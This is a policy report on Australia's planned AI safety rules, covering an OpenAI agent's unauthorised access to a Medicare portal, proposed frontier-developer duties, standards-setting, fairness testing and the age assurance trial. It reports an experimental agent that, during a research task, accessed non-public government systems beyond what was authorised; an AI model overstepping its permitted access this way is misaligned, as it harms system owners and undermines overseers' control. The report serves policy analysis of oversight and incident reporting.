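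The location of training is a difficulty here too. In its October letter, the committee noted that developers were already training models overseas on Australian work without paying for it. If the new condition applies only to training in Australia, it won't help a novelist whose book is in an American training set, and it will give developers a reason to keep training in America. The committee's final report recommended payment for creators, a mechanism to make their rights easier to enforce, and penalties for companies that do not comply, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Testing compliance would require finding out what a model was trained on, so the law would probably have to make developers keep an inventory of their training data and show it to an auditor.

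### The Medicare portal incident

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal, which the agency Services Australia runs. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme.

The agent's task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). It accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI said it had not authorised the agent's actions and had found no evidence that the agent had reached medical records. Albanese said there was no evidence that it had reached personal information, though an investigation was continuing. The agent also accessed three other government systems, according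 to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which cites the Guardian's reporting.

OpenAI's delay in reporting the incident did as much as the access to make it a political matter. OpenAI knew about the incident in August but did not tell the Australian government until September. According to EconoTimes, it gave notice on 10 September by writing to a public mailbox. Services Australia passed the notice to the government's cyber security centre five days later, which may be why other reports date the notification to the middle of the month. OpenAI apologised for the breach and its slow response.

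The agent was an experimental model that OpenAI used for internal training and evaluation. It lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products, and no customer had deployed it. Australian policy had until then concentrated on organisations that release or use AI, and a rule that applied only from release would not have covered this case.

ABC News reports that it is also unclear whether the incident broke any Australian law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that several Australian AI experts called for a prosecution, but Bot Mutiny cites the Guardian's report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties. Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether the incident would have breached the proposed new laws, which were designed in response to it.

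### The rapid review

In September, the government commissioned a review of whether existing laws, governance and information-sharing were good enough for a cyber incident involving AI. The *Terms of Reference*, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) released on 24 September, also covered AI companies' reporting obligations and whether current offences and penalties deterred such incidents. The results were to inform the AI standards. PM&C led the review with several other agencies, including Services Australia, whose own portal was involved, so the review was not independent of the government whose arrangements it examined.

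On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. It has not published the full review, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. Because the findings behind the recommendations remain unpublished, outsiders cannot check Defence Minister Richard Marles's statement that the report showed Australia already had "really good cybersecurity protections in place".

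Recommendation 3 is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would cover, among other things, cyber incidents caused by agents and misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended. The government has accepted this recommendation, which commits it only to considering a rule. EconoTimes points out that the recommendation creates no duty and sets no start date. Recommendation 4 is to encourage companies to report problems, including near misses. The suggested protections are modelled on Australia's "Limited Use" rules, which restrict what agencies may do with information companies give them about a cyber incident.

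Those two recommendations conflict slightly. Companies that expect a penalty will be slow to volunteer embarrassing information, but if reporting alone protects them, they may escape responsibility for serious carelessness. One solution would be to bar the use of a prompt report's contents against the company, while still punishing late reports and any breach that investigators can prove from other evidence.

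Under Recommendation 8, officials would consider changes to the criminal law. One option is criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation. Another is a separate "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when an AI model engages in harmful conduct and the company that developed it "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm".

Serious offences usually depend on what somebody did and what they intended or knew. If an agent enters a computer system and nobody at the company told it to, a prosecutor may struggle to find a person with the guilty intention. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke compared the excuse to that of someone who "didn't know the computer was loaded". Under the second option, a failure-to-prevent offence, liability would depend on the precautions the company took before the event.

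A court would still need to know which conduct counts as harmful. The Medicare incident exposed no personal details as far as Albanese knew, and he called its direct implications minor, so it might not qualify. A court would also need some measure of "reasonable steps". The AI standards could provide one, since a company that had met every requirement would have a good argument that it had acted reasonably. But if the standards were vague, the offence would be too, and companies would find out what the law required only when one of them went on trial.

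### Six duties for frontier companies

On the day he released the recommendations, Albanese also announced what the government wants frontier AI companies to do. Bot Mutiny lists six obligations from the Guardian's report, which said the government "would consider" them. Information Age describes the same announcement more firmly, as a plan to legislate "strong mandatory safety and security protections". The obligations are only short phrases for now, and ministers have not yet announced the choices that would make each one specific enough for an assessor to check.

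The first duty is to maintain security controls at all stages of a model's development and deployment. This coverage of all stages is the most important thing the government has settled, because the duty would apply to an experimental model such as the one in the Medicare incident. The government did not specify the controls in its announcement.

One possible example comes from OpenAI, whose chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the parliamentary committee that the company had added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet in a way it should not. A testable version of this safeguard might require the developer to detect any unapproved connection and halt the model within a set number of minutes. With the company's knowledge, an evaluator could choose when to stage such a connection and measure how long the response took. The law would have to specify who runs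 the exercise, how often, and what happens to a company that fails.

Under the second duty, companies would have to identify and manage serious risks from their models. The government has decided that this is the developer's job and that it extends beyond cyber security, but "serious" needs a threshold. If each company sets its own, the duty will have the same weakness as the voluntary guardrails. The 2025 guidance lists dangerous capabilities that developers should test for, which is a starting point. A binding version could keep that list, state how capable a model must be in each area before extra safeguards apply, and specify those safeguards. The capability levels would be difficult to define and would need regular revision, because tests that separate dangerous models from harmless ones this year may not do so next year.

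The third duty is to allow independent evaluation. The government has named the Australian AI Safety Institute as evaluator but still has to decide when evaluation happens. Testing just before release would miss harm that a model does during training, and testing every internal version would be impossible for an institute of any plausible size. The kind of access also matters, because an evaluator who can only type questions into the public product learns much less than one who can examine the model with its safeguards switched off.

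The duty would require companies to permit testing. On the announced wording, a company could allow the tests, watch its model fail badly and release it the next day without breaching this duty, although it might then breach the second. A stronger duty would attach a consequence to the result, such as delaying the release until the developer fixes the fault. The government would then have to put a lot of trust in the tests, and it is disputed whether good results in an evaluation predict good behaviour afterwards.

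The fourth, rapid notification of incidents, comes closest to the Medicare case, and the dates of that case show how much depends on the drafting. The incident happened on 18 June, OpenAI became aware of it in August, and the government received the email on 10 September, twelve weeks after the incident. If the law had set a 72-hour deadline starting from the incident, OpenAI would have been in breach before it knew there was anything to report. If the deadline had started when the company became aware, the report would have been due in August, several weeks earlier than it came but still well after the access. Starting the deadline at awareness is fairer, and most people would probably choose it. But it gives companies a reason not to look for incidents, so it works only alongside a duty to monitor.

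Notification also needs a threshold for what to report. A test based on serious harm might have excused OpenAI, because the consequences appear to have been minor. ABC News reports that the duty would cover incidents such as misaligned behaviour. That would include this incident but also many others, because developers see models do unintended things in routine tests. A workable rule might cover misaligned behaviour that affects a computer system outside the developer's control, and leave behaviour inside a closed test to less urgent reports. The rule also needs to specify where developers send reports. OpenAI sent its warning to a public mailbox, and it took five more days to reach the cyber security centre. A single reporting line, staffed at all hours, would be among the cheapest items in the plan.

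The fifth duty is to maintain and publish safety and security frameworks, which explain how a developer tests for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. Several of the largest developers already publish one. This is the easiest of the six duties to check, since anyone can see whether a document is on a website. For the duty to have much effect, the law would have to set minimum contents and a deadline for revisions and, above all, require developers to follow their frameworks. The duty as announced covers only maintaining and publishing them. A company that promised very little and kept its promise would be in a stronger legal position than one that promised a lot and sometimes fell short.

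The sixth and vaguest duty is to respond to updated standards and rules as technologies change. This is sensible, because an Act passed in 2027 won't describe the models of 2029 very well. But the government has to say whether a minister, the new regulator or a standards committee may change the rules, since any of them could then impose large costs on a company without a new vote in Parliament. To make the duty testable, the government would also need to set a deadline for complying with each change and provide for models already in use, which a developer may not be able to alter quickly without withdrawing them.

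A financial penalty is supposed to back these requirements, but the government has not said how large it would be. A fixed maximum would matter less to richer companies, while a penalty set as a share of revenue would grow with the company. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, doubts that either would be enough. According to Bot Mutiny, he told the Guardian that it was "almost impossible to fine them enough" and that the people in charge should be criminally liable. The failure-to-prevent offence in its present form would not make those people liable, because it applies to the company.

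### The regulator and the AI Safety Institute

Under the plan, the AI Safety Institute, which sits in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, would evaluate models, and the new regulator would enforce the duties and impose penalties. Similarly, the laboratory that measures a kettle's leakage current does not decide whether to prosecute its maker. In both cases, the separation lets evaluators report an awkward or uncertain result without also having to decide what to do about it.

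A regulator that relies on another body's tests also needs the legal power to obtain them, and companies need a way to challenge results they believe are wrong. The announcement did not settle where the regulator would sit, how large it would be or whether it could demand documents and enter premises. Australia already has a model for a specialist regulator that deals with large foreign technology companies. The eSafety Commissioner, appointed in 2015, now enforces the ban on social media accounts for children under 16.

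The institute's ability to do its part is more doubtful. Its funding of just under $30 million over four years has to cover its advice to ministers and regulators as well as any evaluations. The government set that budget before it planned a mandatory scheme that would depend on evaluations. The rapid review seems to acknowledge this difficulty, as it recommends that the institute consider what capacity it needs for technical research and evaluation.

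The Australian Computer Society made the same point about people. It wants the government to "set clear capability requirements" for those who test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents. Its chief executive, Prins Ralson, asked in Information Age, "Where are those people in the plan?" The society is right about this, though as a professional body for technology workers it has an interest in formal requirements for them. A duty to allow independent evaluation does little good if the evaluators can't recognise a dangerous model, and the people who can are in demand at the companies being evaluated, which pay far more than a public service department.

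The Joint Select Committee's October letter instead proposed placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. Such an expert might have learned of the Medicare incident in August, when OpenAI did, whereas an institute in Australia that evaluates finished models would have had no reason to look for it. The proposal has drawbacks familiar from other kinds of inspection. Experts who work inside a company for years may come to share its views, and a foreign developer might refuse to give an Australian official access to its most secret work. OpenAI has not publicly supported placing experts inside companies, but Kwon told the committee that the company would support mandatory reporting of incidents like the Medicare one.

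### Deployers and the five consumer-safety priorities

Most Australian organisations that use AI will find no safety duty addressed to them in any of this. On the proposals so far, coverage looks roughly like this:

| Organisation | What the planned AI standards would ask of it |
|---|---|
| Owner of a data centre above the threshold | Energy and water rules, with further obligations for the largest |
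| Frontier AI company that trains models in Australia | The training conditions and the six duties |
| Frontier AI company that trains elsewhere but operates in Australia | The six duties |
| Developer of less advanced AI | No safety duty announced |
| Deployer, such as a lender, hospital or employer | No safety duty announced |

The small lender that bought a credit-scoring tool would be in the last row, and the tool's supplier probably in the row above. These standards would not require either of them to test the tool for bias. The mandatory guardrails that the government proposed in 2024 and then dropped would have required such testing. The frontier duties do not replace those guardrails, because they address the risk that a frontier model takes an action nobody authorised. A credit-scoring tool does harm by working as designed on people its designer did not consider.

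To address these cases, the government released a list of AI consumer-safety priorities on 20 July, five days after announcing the standards. *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care* (Carolino, 2026) names five: consumer protection, a digital duty of care, privacy, workplace safety and a framework for automated decision-making. These are plans to change or apply other laws, and they are at different stages.

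Consumer protection is the furthest along. An Act on unfair trading practices received assent on 6 July 2026 and starts on 1 July 2027. According to Mills, it contains a broad prohibition on unfair trading that may cover some uses of AI to manipulate customers. The government is also consulting on algorithmic manipulation and on surveillance pricing, in which a shop uses what it knows about a customer to set the price that customer sees. These measures would bind deployers directly, since the shop sets the price.

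The digital duty of care would make AI companies responsible for building safety into their products. This should help people who use chatbots or companion apps. It would do less for loan applicants if it covered the company that makes the scoring software but not the lender that chose the cut-off score.

A separate consultation is under way on stronger privacy law, which matters to the lender because its tool uses personal information. Privacy rules can let the applicant find out what data the lender used and can limit what it collects, but they do not normally require the score to be accurate or fair.

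Workplace safety would cover employers that use AI to manage staff. The Joint Select Committee heard that workers often feel that management has imposed AI on them, and it recommended that the government encourage genuine consultation before employers introduce an AI tool. However, employers could ignore this encouragement without consequence because it would not be a duty.

The framework for automated decision-making sounds closest to what the applicant needs, but much depends on whether it will cover private lenders or only government agencies. Agencies do need it. In an audit that Mills describes, the Australian National Audit Office found weaknesses in how the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing managed AI risks, including too little formal assessment of AI risks related to the compliance of health providers. The department deploys AI with the support of lawyers, auditors and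 a whole-of-government AI policy, so a firm of twenty people relying on voluntary guidance is unlikely to be doing better.

Together, the priorities could protect people from many kinds of misuse, but they are organised by type of harm rather than by type of system. As the government has described them so far, none clearly requires deployers to test a high-risk system before using it. The automated-decision framework or the privacy reforms could still add that requirement. If they don't, Australia will have binding safety rules for a few frontier developers but will rely mostly on remedies after harm has occurred for the tools that decide who gets a loan.

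### The government's case and the state of the legislation

Albanese defends the order of the government's steps by arguing that the law has to get ahead of a fast-changing technology, or at least catch up with it, and that Australia is a "first mover". The July release said the framework for data centres and AI training would be the first that any government had legislated. That may be true of the combination, but the European Union already imposes safety duties on model developers.

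The stronger part of the case is Australia's leverage. The country has land, a stable government and, in the consultation paper's words, the standing of "a trusted Five Eyes member", a reference to the intelligence alliance with the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Companies want to build there, and in July ministers presented clear national rules as something investors would welcome. Starting with frontier companies also keeps the number of regulated firms small enough for a new regulator to know each of them well. The weakness is that the government is also trying to attract these companies. The rapid review recommended encouraging them to set up research, training and safety work in Australia, and ministers may be reluctant to see a company fined soon after they have announced a large investment from it.

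Parliament's Joint Select Committee had handed down the final report of its inquiry by 24 November, with more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business. The committee supported an AI safety regulator, noting that Albanese had already announced one, and wanted a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor AI. It also backed data centres and frontier training in Australia, subject to national standards on energy, water and local impact. The inquiry was bipartisan, with an opposition co-chair, but the Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported an accusation that the government had vetted the October letter before the committee sent it, and one senator's concern about interference.

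The committee's recommendations have no legal force, and the government has not yet responded to them. Reuters reported on 10 November that the AI legislation was still due next year. Companies that want to prepare can work from a consultation paper, a list of recommendations and six phrases from a press conference, but they have no draft clauses.

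## How a principle becomes a requirement that can be tested

The six duties for frontier AI companies are still principles, and somebody will have to turn them into requirements. Standards committees have done this kind of work for a century and have already published several documents on how to measure the bias, robustness and quality of AI systems. Those documents give much more guidance on how to measure these properties than on how good the results must be.

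### From proposal to publication

A proposal to Standards Australia can ask for a new document, a revision of an existing one, or the adoption of an international standard with or without changes (Standards Australia's *Submitting a Proposal*). Proposals that pass a first assessment go to an online consultation, where anyone can register and vote to support the project, object or abstain (Standards Australia's *Proposal Consultation*). Objectors have to give reasons.

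If the project goes ahead, a technical committee discusses its scope and working groups write the text. The public then has nine weeks to comment on the draft, and the committee considers the comments, redrafts where necessary and votes. According to Standards Australia's *Our Process*, a vote against the draft counts only if the member gives technical grounds for it. This rule matters more for AI than for electrical appliances. A member who thinks a limit on leakage current is too high can cite research on electric shocks, but one who thinks a fairness threshold is too lax may have only a moral objection and will have to find a technical way to express it.

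Many AI standards start overseas. According to the Consumers' Federation of Australia's *Artificial intelligence*, Australia's committee on AI, IT-043, forms the country's position in SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI. SC 42 first met in 2018. By September 2025 it had 49 participating countries, 26 observers and more than 800 experts, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). It had published 40 documents and was working on 61 more. Wael William Diab, its founding chair, describes the voting rule as "one country one vote", so Australia's vote counts as much as the United States' or China's.

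When SC 42 finishes a text, Standards Australia can adopt it, as it did with ISO/IEC 42001. Australia could change the text at that point, but that would defeat much of the purpose of a shared standard, which is to let one set of procedures satisfy customers in many countries. Australians who want to influence an AI standard therefore do best to get involved while SC 42 is still drafting it. This was unusually easy in October 2025, when Standards Australia hosted the committee in Sydney and expected more than 180 experts (Standards Australia, 2025).

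### Who sits on the committees

According to Standards Australia's *How to Participate*, more than 1,200 organisations nominate the 5,000 or more experts on its technical committees. The Consumers' Federation has a seat on committee IT-043.

This system favours people who already belong to an organisation. A job applicant rejected by a hiring tool is unlikely to have an association to nominate her, and may not know that a tool was involved. Committee work also takes a lot of time, most of it unpaid. A large technology company can make it part of somebody's job, while a community group may have one volunteer to cover several committees. Small businesses, First Nations communities and people affected by AI systems' decisions are probably the least represented, though this varies by committee.

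SC 42 has made efforts to widen participation. In 2018 it resolved to include societal concerns in its programme. It now holds its main meetings partly online, and about half of attendees join remotely. It also runs workshops twice a year for people outside the committee and maintains links with more than 85 other bodies. The number of member countries grew by about 15% in the year to September 2025, and more than a third of them are developing countries. In Australia, the Consumers' Federation invites people to represent it on technical committees. These are improvements, but little can be inferred from the number of countries about who employs the experts, because a developing country's delegation can also consist of vendors.

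### Five steps from principle to test

Take the principle that AI should not discriminate unfairly, and a tool that picks job applicants for interview. To make the principle testable, somebody has to take five steps:

1. Define the property. "Fair" might mean that applicants from two groups have similar chances of an interview.
2. Choose a measure, such as one group's selection rate divided by the other's.
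3. Set a threshold, such as a ratio of at least 0.8.
4. Specify the sample and conditions: how many applicants, from where, for which jobs, and with which version of the tool.
5. State the decision rule, which turns a measurement with some uncertainty in it into a pass or a fail.

If any step is missing, two competent assessors can test the same tool and disagree about whether it passed.

Published ISO/IEC documents cover some of the steps from a principle to a testable requirement. ISO/IEC TR 24027 explains where bias in AI systems comes from and describes several measures of fairness. It is a technical report (TR), which contains information but no requirements, so nobody can comply with it or breach it. ISO/IEC TS 12791, a technical specification, covers ways to reduce unwanted bias during a system's life.

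Robustness means, roughly, that a system keeps working when conditions change. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 surveys ways to assess it in neural networks. ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers formal methods, which can prove that a network's output stays the same for every input within a given range, such as every version of a photograph darkened by up to a set amount. ISO/IEC 25059 lists the quality characteristics an AI system should have, ISO/IEC TS 4213 covers how to measure the performance of systems that sort things into classes, and the ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality.

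| Step | Bias | Robustness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the property | TR 24027 gives concepts; the user picks the groups | TR 24029-1 | 25059 |
| Choose a measure | TR 24027 describes several; the user picks | TR 24029-1 and 24029-2 describe several | TS 4213 for performance, 5259 for data |
| Set a threshold | Left to the user | Left to the user | Left to the user |
| Specify sample and conditions | General guidance | The user specifies the range of inputs | TS 4213 gives guidance on test data |
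| State the decision rule | Left to the user | Left to the user, though a formal proof leaves little doubt | TS 4213 describes statistical tests; the user picks |

The gap in the third row is deliberate. SC 42 writes "horizontal" standards, which are meant for every industry, and an error rate that is acceptable for recommending films would be alarming in a system that looks for tumours. The committee behind the kettle standard can set a limit on leakage current because it deals with one family of products and a well-understood injury. Thresholds for AI are more likely to come from groups with a narrower subject, and SC 42 has set up joint groups on health and financial systems. It is also working on a series about testing AI systems and a framework for conformity assessment schemes.

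The July 2025 technical standard from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency turns the AI Ethics Principles into technical requirements and guidelines for public agencies. But the OECD's entry on the *AI Technical Standard* (2026) notes that agencies are encouraged but not required to use it, and lists inconsistent adoption among the risks.

### A hiring tool that both passes and fails

Suppose the tool selects 120 of 400 applicants from group A and 21 of 100 from group B. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, so the ratio is 0.70, below the threshold of 0.8. That threshold comes from the "four-fifths rule", which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission devised to detect adverse effects on particular groups. Australia has not legislated the rule, but the Australian Human Rights Commission has referred to it as a benchmark, according to the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance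 Technology Trial Part D Age Estimation* (2025).

A ratio of 0.70 looks like a fail. But 100 applicants is a small group, and three more selections from group B would have brought the ratio to exactly 0.8. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. The usual method works with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is

√(1/21 − 1/100 + 1/120 − 1/400) ≈ 0.21.

Going 1.96 standard errors either side of ln 0.70, and converting back, gives a 95% interval from about 0.47 to 1.05. The data are compatible with a tool that strongly disadvantages group B and with one that slightly favours it. The result then depends on the decision rule:

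- If the assessor simply compares the measured ratio with 0.8, the tool fails.
- If the tool fails only when the whole interval lies below 0.8, it passes, because the interval extends to 1.05.
- If the tool passes only when the whole interval lies above 0.8, it fails.

The second rule favours the vendor when the result is uncertain, so the fewer people a vendor tests, the wider the interval and the easier it is to pass. The third rule favours applicants, but it is very demanding with a sample this small. Even a tool that selected exactly 30% of both groups would fail, since its interval would start at about 0.72. With ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates as before, the original tool's interval would run from about 0.62 to just under 0.80, and it would fail under all three rules. A good requirement therefore sets a minimum sample size as well as a threshold.

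The choice of measure matters as much. The same tool rejects 70% of group A and 79% of group B, a ratio of 0.89. A vendor who applied the four-fifths rule to rejections instead of selections would pass without changing the tool.

Reasonable measures of fairness can also conflict. Suppose that 160 of the applicants in group A and 28 in group B could do the job well, and that the tool selects only from these people. If it picks 120 of the 160 and 21 of the 28, capable applicants have a 75% chance of selection in either group, but the ratio of overall selection rates is still 0.70. Picking three more capable people from group B would raise that ratio to 0.8, but capable applicants would then have an 86% chance in group B and a 75% chance in group A.

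If a tool selects only capable people, and the groups contain different shares of them, it can't equalise both measures at once, however well it is engineered. The employer also probably infers who "could do the job well" from past managers' ratings, which may carry the bias that the test is meant to find. Somebody has to decide which measure matters more for this use, and a requirement only to "test for fairness" leaves that decision to whoever runs the test.

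### Showing that a failure is rare

Sel
ection decisions are frequent, so data from a few hundred applicants provides some information. The frontier duties mostly concern events that should almost never happen, such as an agent breaking into a government portal, and these require far more testing.

If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the bound is about 3/*n*.

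A thousand clean trials thus show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the evaluator needs roughly 47,000 trials with no further failures. If the developer changes the model to fix the fault, a strict assessor would restart the count.

The assumption that trials are independent is a problem, because thirty thousand rewordings of the same hundred prompts may provide little more evidence than a hundred trials. The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test. OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare statistics portal during an ordinary research task, and any number of failure-free trials on a different kind of task would have been weak evidence that it wouldn't. The bound doesn't cover attackers' inputs either, because attackers search for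 one that works instead of choosing at random.

The right failure threshold depends on how much people use the system. An agent that attempts a million tasks a year could fail 100 times at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Cost will limit how many trials evaluators can run. If each trial took $10 of computing, 30,000 trials would cost $300,000 for one version of one model. A large developer could easily afford that, but the AI Safety Institute, which has about $7 million a year for all its work, could not afford it often.

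### The Age Assurance Technology Trial

Australia has already tried to test a class of AI systems against standards. Before the ban on social media accounts for under-16s, the government commissioned the Age Check Certification Scheme, a British body that certifies age-checking software, to run a trial of such products. The trial report is dated August 2025. The trial covered more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors, according to the Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings*. Some checked documents, but the most relevant here used AI to estimate age from a face.

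The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part B Methodology & Ethics* (2025) describes the several standards the trial team used. ISO/IEC 25010 supplied general software qualities, such as reliability and security. ISO/IEC 27566-1, then a final draft, supplied a framework for age checks, under which systems should express their uncertainty and be evaluated across demographic groups. IEEE 2089.1, from an American engineers' association, supplied metrics. Other standards covered software testing and attempts to fool a camera.

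About 1,250 to 1,300 students took part, at eleven schools in five states and territories. Mystery shoppers tried to get past the systems in disguise or with altered images, and the team fed a set of more than 1,100 selfies, plus images from the schools, to the vendors' software. In all it ran about 28,000 facial image tests. It wanted at least 1,067 participants overall, for a margin of error of 3 percentage points, and at least 384 in any subgroup, for a margin of 5. (The formula printed beside these numbers is missing a factor of a quarter, but the numbers are right.)

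For a service that admits people aged 16 and over, the average results of six providers were as follows:

| True age | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | 25% | – |
| 13 | 38% | – |
| 14 | 59% | – |
| 15 | 73% | – |
| 16 | – | 14% |
| 17 | – | 9% |
| 18 | – | 2% |

These figures make the technology look somewhat better than it was, because the team left out two providers that performed consistently badly at this age. The accompanying text gives lower rejection rates than the table for 16- and 17-year-olds, 8.5% and 2.6%, which are close to the table's figures for people a year older. The average error in estimated age was between two and three years, which helps explain why the systems had trouble telling 15-year-olds from 16-year-olds.

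The team's answer was a buffer, meaning that a service could admit only people who look several years older than the limit and ask everyone closer to it for other proof. This lets fewer children through, but more eligible people have to show a document. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Age Estimation Test Report* (2025) on one vendor, VerifyMy, gives an idea of how large this trade-off can be. In schools, an older version of its software wrongly accepted 11 of 16 fifteen-year-olds and wrongly rejected 2 of 24 sixteen-year-olds. In the laboratory, a newer version tested without a buffer wrongly accepted 11% of fifteen-year-olds and wrongly rejected 79% of sixteen-year-olds. This isn't a clean comparison, because the images and conditions also differed, but the results for the same product varied widely.

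The team had a problem with step three when assessing differences between groups, because it was unclear what the 1% limit on differences in error in IEEE 2089.1 is a percentage of. The team reported the ambiguity to the committee, which promised to fix it, and used the four-fifths rule instead. The average error was 2.55 years for people with the lightest skin, 2.60 for those in the middle and 3.01 for those with the darkest. Dividing the last figure by the average of all three gives 1.11, which is within the permitted range of 0.80 to 1.25, and the team concluded that there was "no significant evidence of adverse impact".

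The arithmetic is correct, but other choices were available. The darkest-skinned group's error was 18% larger than the lightest-skinned group's, which still passes, but by a much smaller margin than when compared with the average. It would have failed on some readings of the 1% limit. The team also acknowledged that average error is an incomplete measure and that wrongful acceptances and rejections by skin tone deserved a closer look.

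VerifyMy's laboratory results support that caution. At the 16+ gate, its software wrongly accepted 2.2% of under-age images of people with the lightest skin, 7.2% in the middle group and 3.5% in the darkest-skinned group. The testers rated these disparities "low" or "medium" because they measured each group's distance from the average in percentage points and reserved "high" for gaps above 4 points. As a ratio, the middle group's rate is more than three times the lightest group's, which fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin. The darkest-skinned group had only 252 images, below the trial's target of 384, and its margin of error of about 6 points is wider than the 4-point threshold for a "high" rating.

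The sharpest dispute has been about First Nations people. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part A Main Report* (2025) reports as a headline finding that systems performed "broadly consistently across demographic groups, including Indigenous populations". But in the detailed volume on age estimation, the same team wrote that its subgroup samples were inadequate and that the question needed further work. The detailed volume is more credible, because finding no difference in a small sample doesn't show that the groups fare equally, just as an interval that includes 1 doesn't show it for the hiring tool.

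The Guardian analysed the trial's data and found that the software was less accurate for people of Indigenous or south-east Asian background, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis*. A Reuters story published in Dawn, *Australian report raises concerns over age-verification software ahead of teen social ban* (2025), highlighted the trial's own admission that some groups experienced "unacceptable" inaccuracy. Better test data would help, but the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Age Assurance Data Access Study* found that representative images of children are scarce for ethical, legal and financial reasons.

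Other critics objected to how the trial was run. John Pane of Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, resigned from the trial's advisory board. The Free Speech Union of Australia, which campaigns against such restrictions, complained that the trial team had chosen the only peer reviewer. The reviewer, Toby Walsh, is the AI researcher who later doubted that fines could deter frontier companies. In his published statement, he praised the evaluation proposal but did not discuss the results. He had asked for attention to sample sizes for minority groups and was satisfied with the revised plan, but the samples were still too small. It is also uncomfortable that the Age Check Certification Scheme had certified VerifyMy's age estimation before it led the trial, although the trial had an ethics committee and rules on conflicts of interest.

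The trade publication Biometric Update defended the trial in *AATT advisory board member critiques age assurance trial with hyperbole*, arguing that the team needed only one deployable product to show that age checks can be done. This is a fair reading of the trial's remit. The team wrote that the trial was not conformity assessment and that vendors would need independent certification of their own products. But a parent or a regulator wants to know whether the products on sale do this well enough, which is a much stronger claim than that age checks can be done.

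The software keeps changing, and NIST adds new algorithms to its tests as vendors submit them. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that the lowest rate of wrongful acceptance in one update was about 1.7% under a "Challenge 25" rule, under which anyone who looks younger than 25 is asked for proof of age. That is an easier task than separating 15 from 16, so it does not overturn the Australian figures, but the 2025 results should not be taken as current for any particular product.

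### The judgement in every threshold

A better trial could have measured how often each system makes each kind of mistake, for whom, and with what uncertainty, but not how many mistakes are acceptable. The trial team called that "a policy question" and did not try to answer it. Britain's digital regulators face a similar question. Their cooperation forum, the DRCF, proposed that vendors publish their error rates beside a simple indicator of accuracy, but the ranges for that indicator still needed research and consultation.

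If 1,000 fifteen-year-olds and 1,000 sixteen-year-olds tried to open an account with a minimum age of 16, then at the average rates in the trial, 733 of the younger group would get in and 139 of the older group would be turned away. At the rates of VerifyMy's newer version, 106 would get in and 791 would be turned away. The stricter system keeps out 627 more children but inconveniences 652 more eligible teenagers. Anyone who thinks wrongly admitting a child is even slightly worse than wrongly asking a teenager for a document should prefer it. But it also wrongly rejected at least two thirds of eighteen- to twenty-year-olds, which weakens the case for it. The case is weaker still for teenagers who have no document to show.

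People can disagree about those weights without either side having made a mistake about the software. The same is true of the 0.8 in the four-fifths rule, the 1% in IEEE 2089.1 and the failure rate that a frontier model would have to beat. Engineers can work out the consequences of each number and whom it would affect, and a consensus committee is a good place to do that. It is a less obvious place to choose the number, because the people who will live with the mistakes are mostly not on the committee and a vote against needs technical grounds. A minister or Parliament at least has to answer for the choice, and could publish the reasons for a threshold alongside it.

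## Who checks compliance: certification, accreditation and government assurance

An Australian company that wants outside confirmation that it manages AI responsibly can seek certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard that Standards Australia adopted in 2024. Federal agencies do most of their own checking, under a government policy that requires them to assess their AI systems and publish statements about them. In both cases the checkers mostly examine records and procedures, so a good result is weaker evidence about the AI system than buyers and the public might assume.

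### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. Suppose the company behind the hiring tool in the earlier example, which selected 30% of applicants from group A and 21% from group B, wants a certificate. Going by two summaries, IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* (2024) and Sprinto's *ISO 42001 Clauses*, it would have to do roughly this:

- Clause 4, context: work out what affects its use of AI, who has an interest in it, and which activities the management system will cover. It also identifies its role, because a company that builds a tool has different responsibilities from one that uses it.
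- Clause 5, leadership: have senior managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities.
- Clause 6, planning: assess the risks of the tool, decide how to treat them, assess its effects on people, and set objectives.
- Clause 7, support: provide money and competent staff, make sure they know the policy, and keep documents in order.
- Clause 8, operation: carry out the plans as it designs, deploys, monitors and changes the tool.
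- Clause 9, evaluation: measure how well all this is working, run internal audits and report to senior managers.
- Clause 10, improvement: when something goes wrong, find the cause and correct it.

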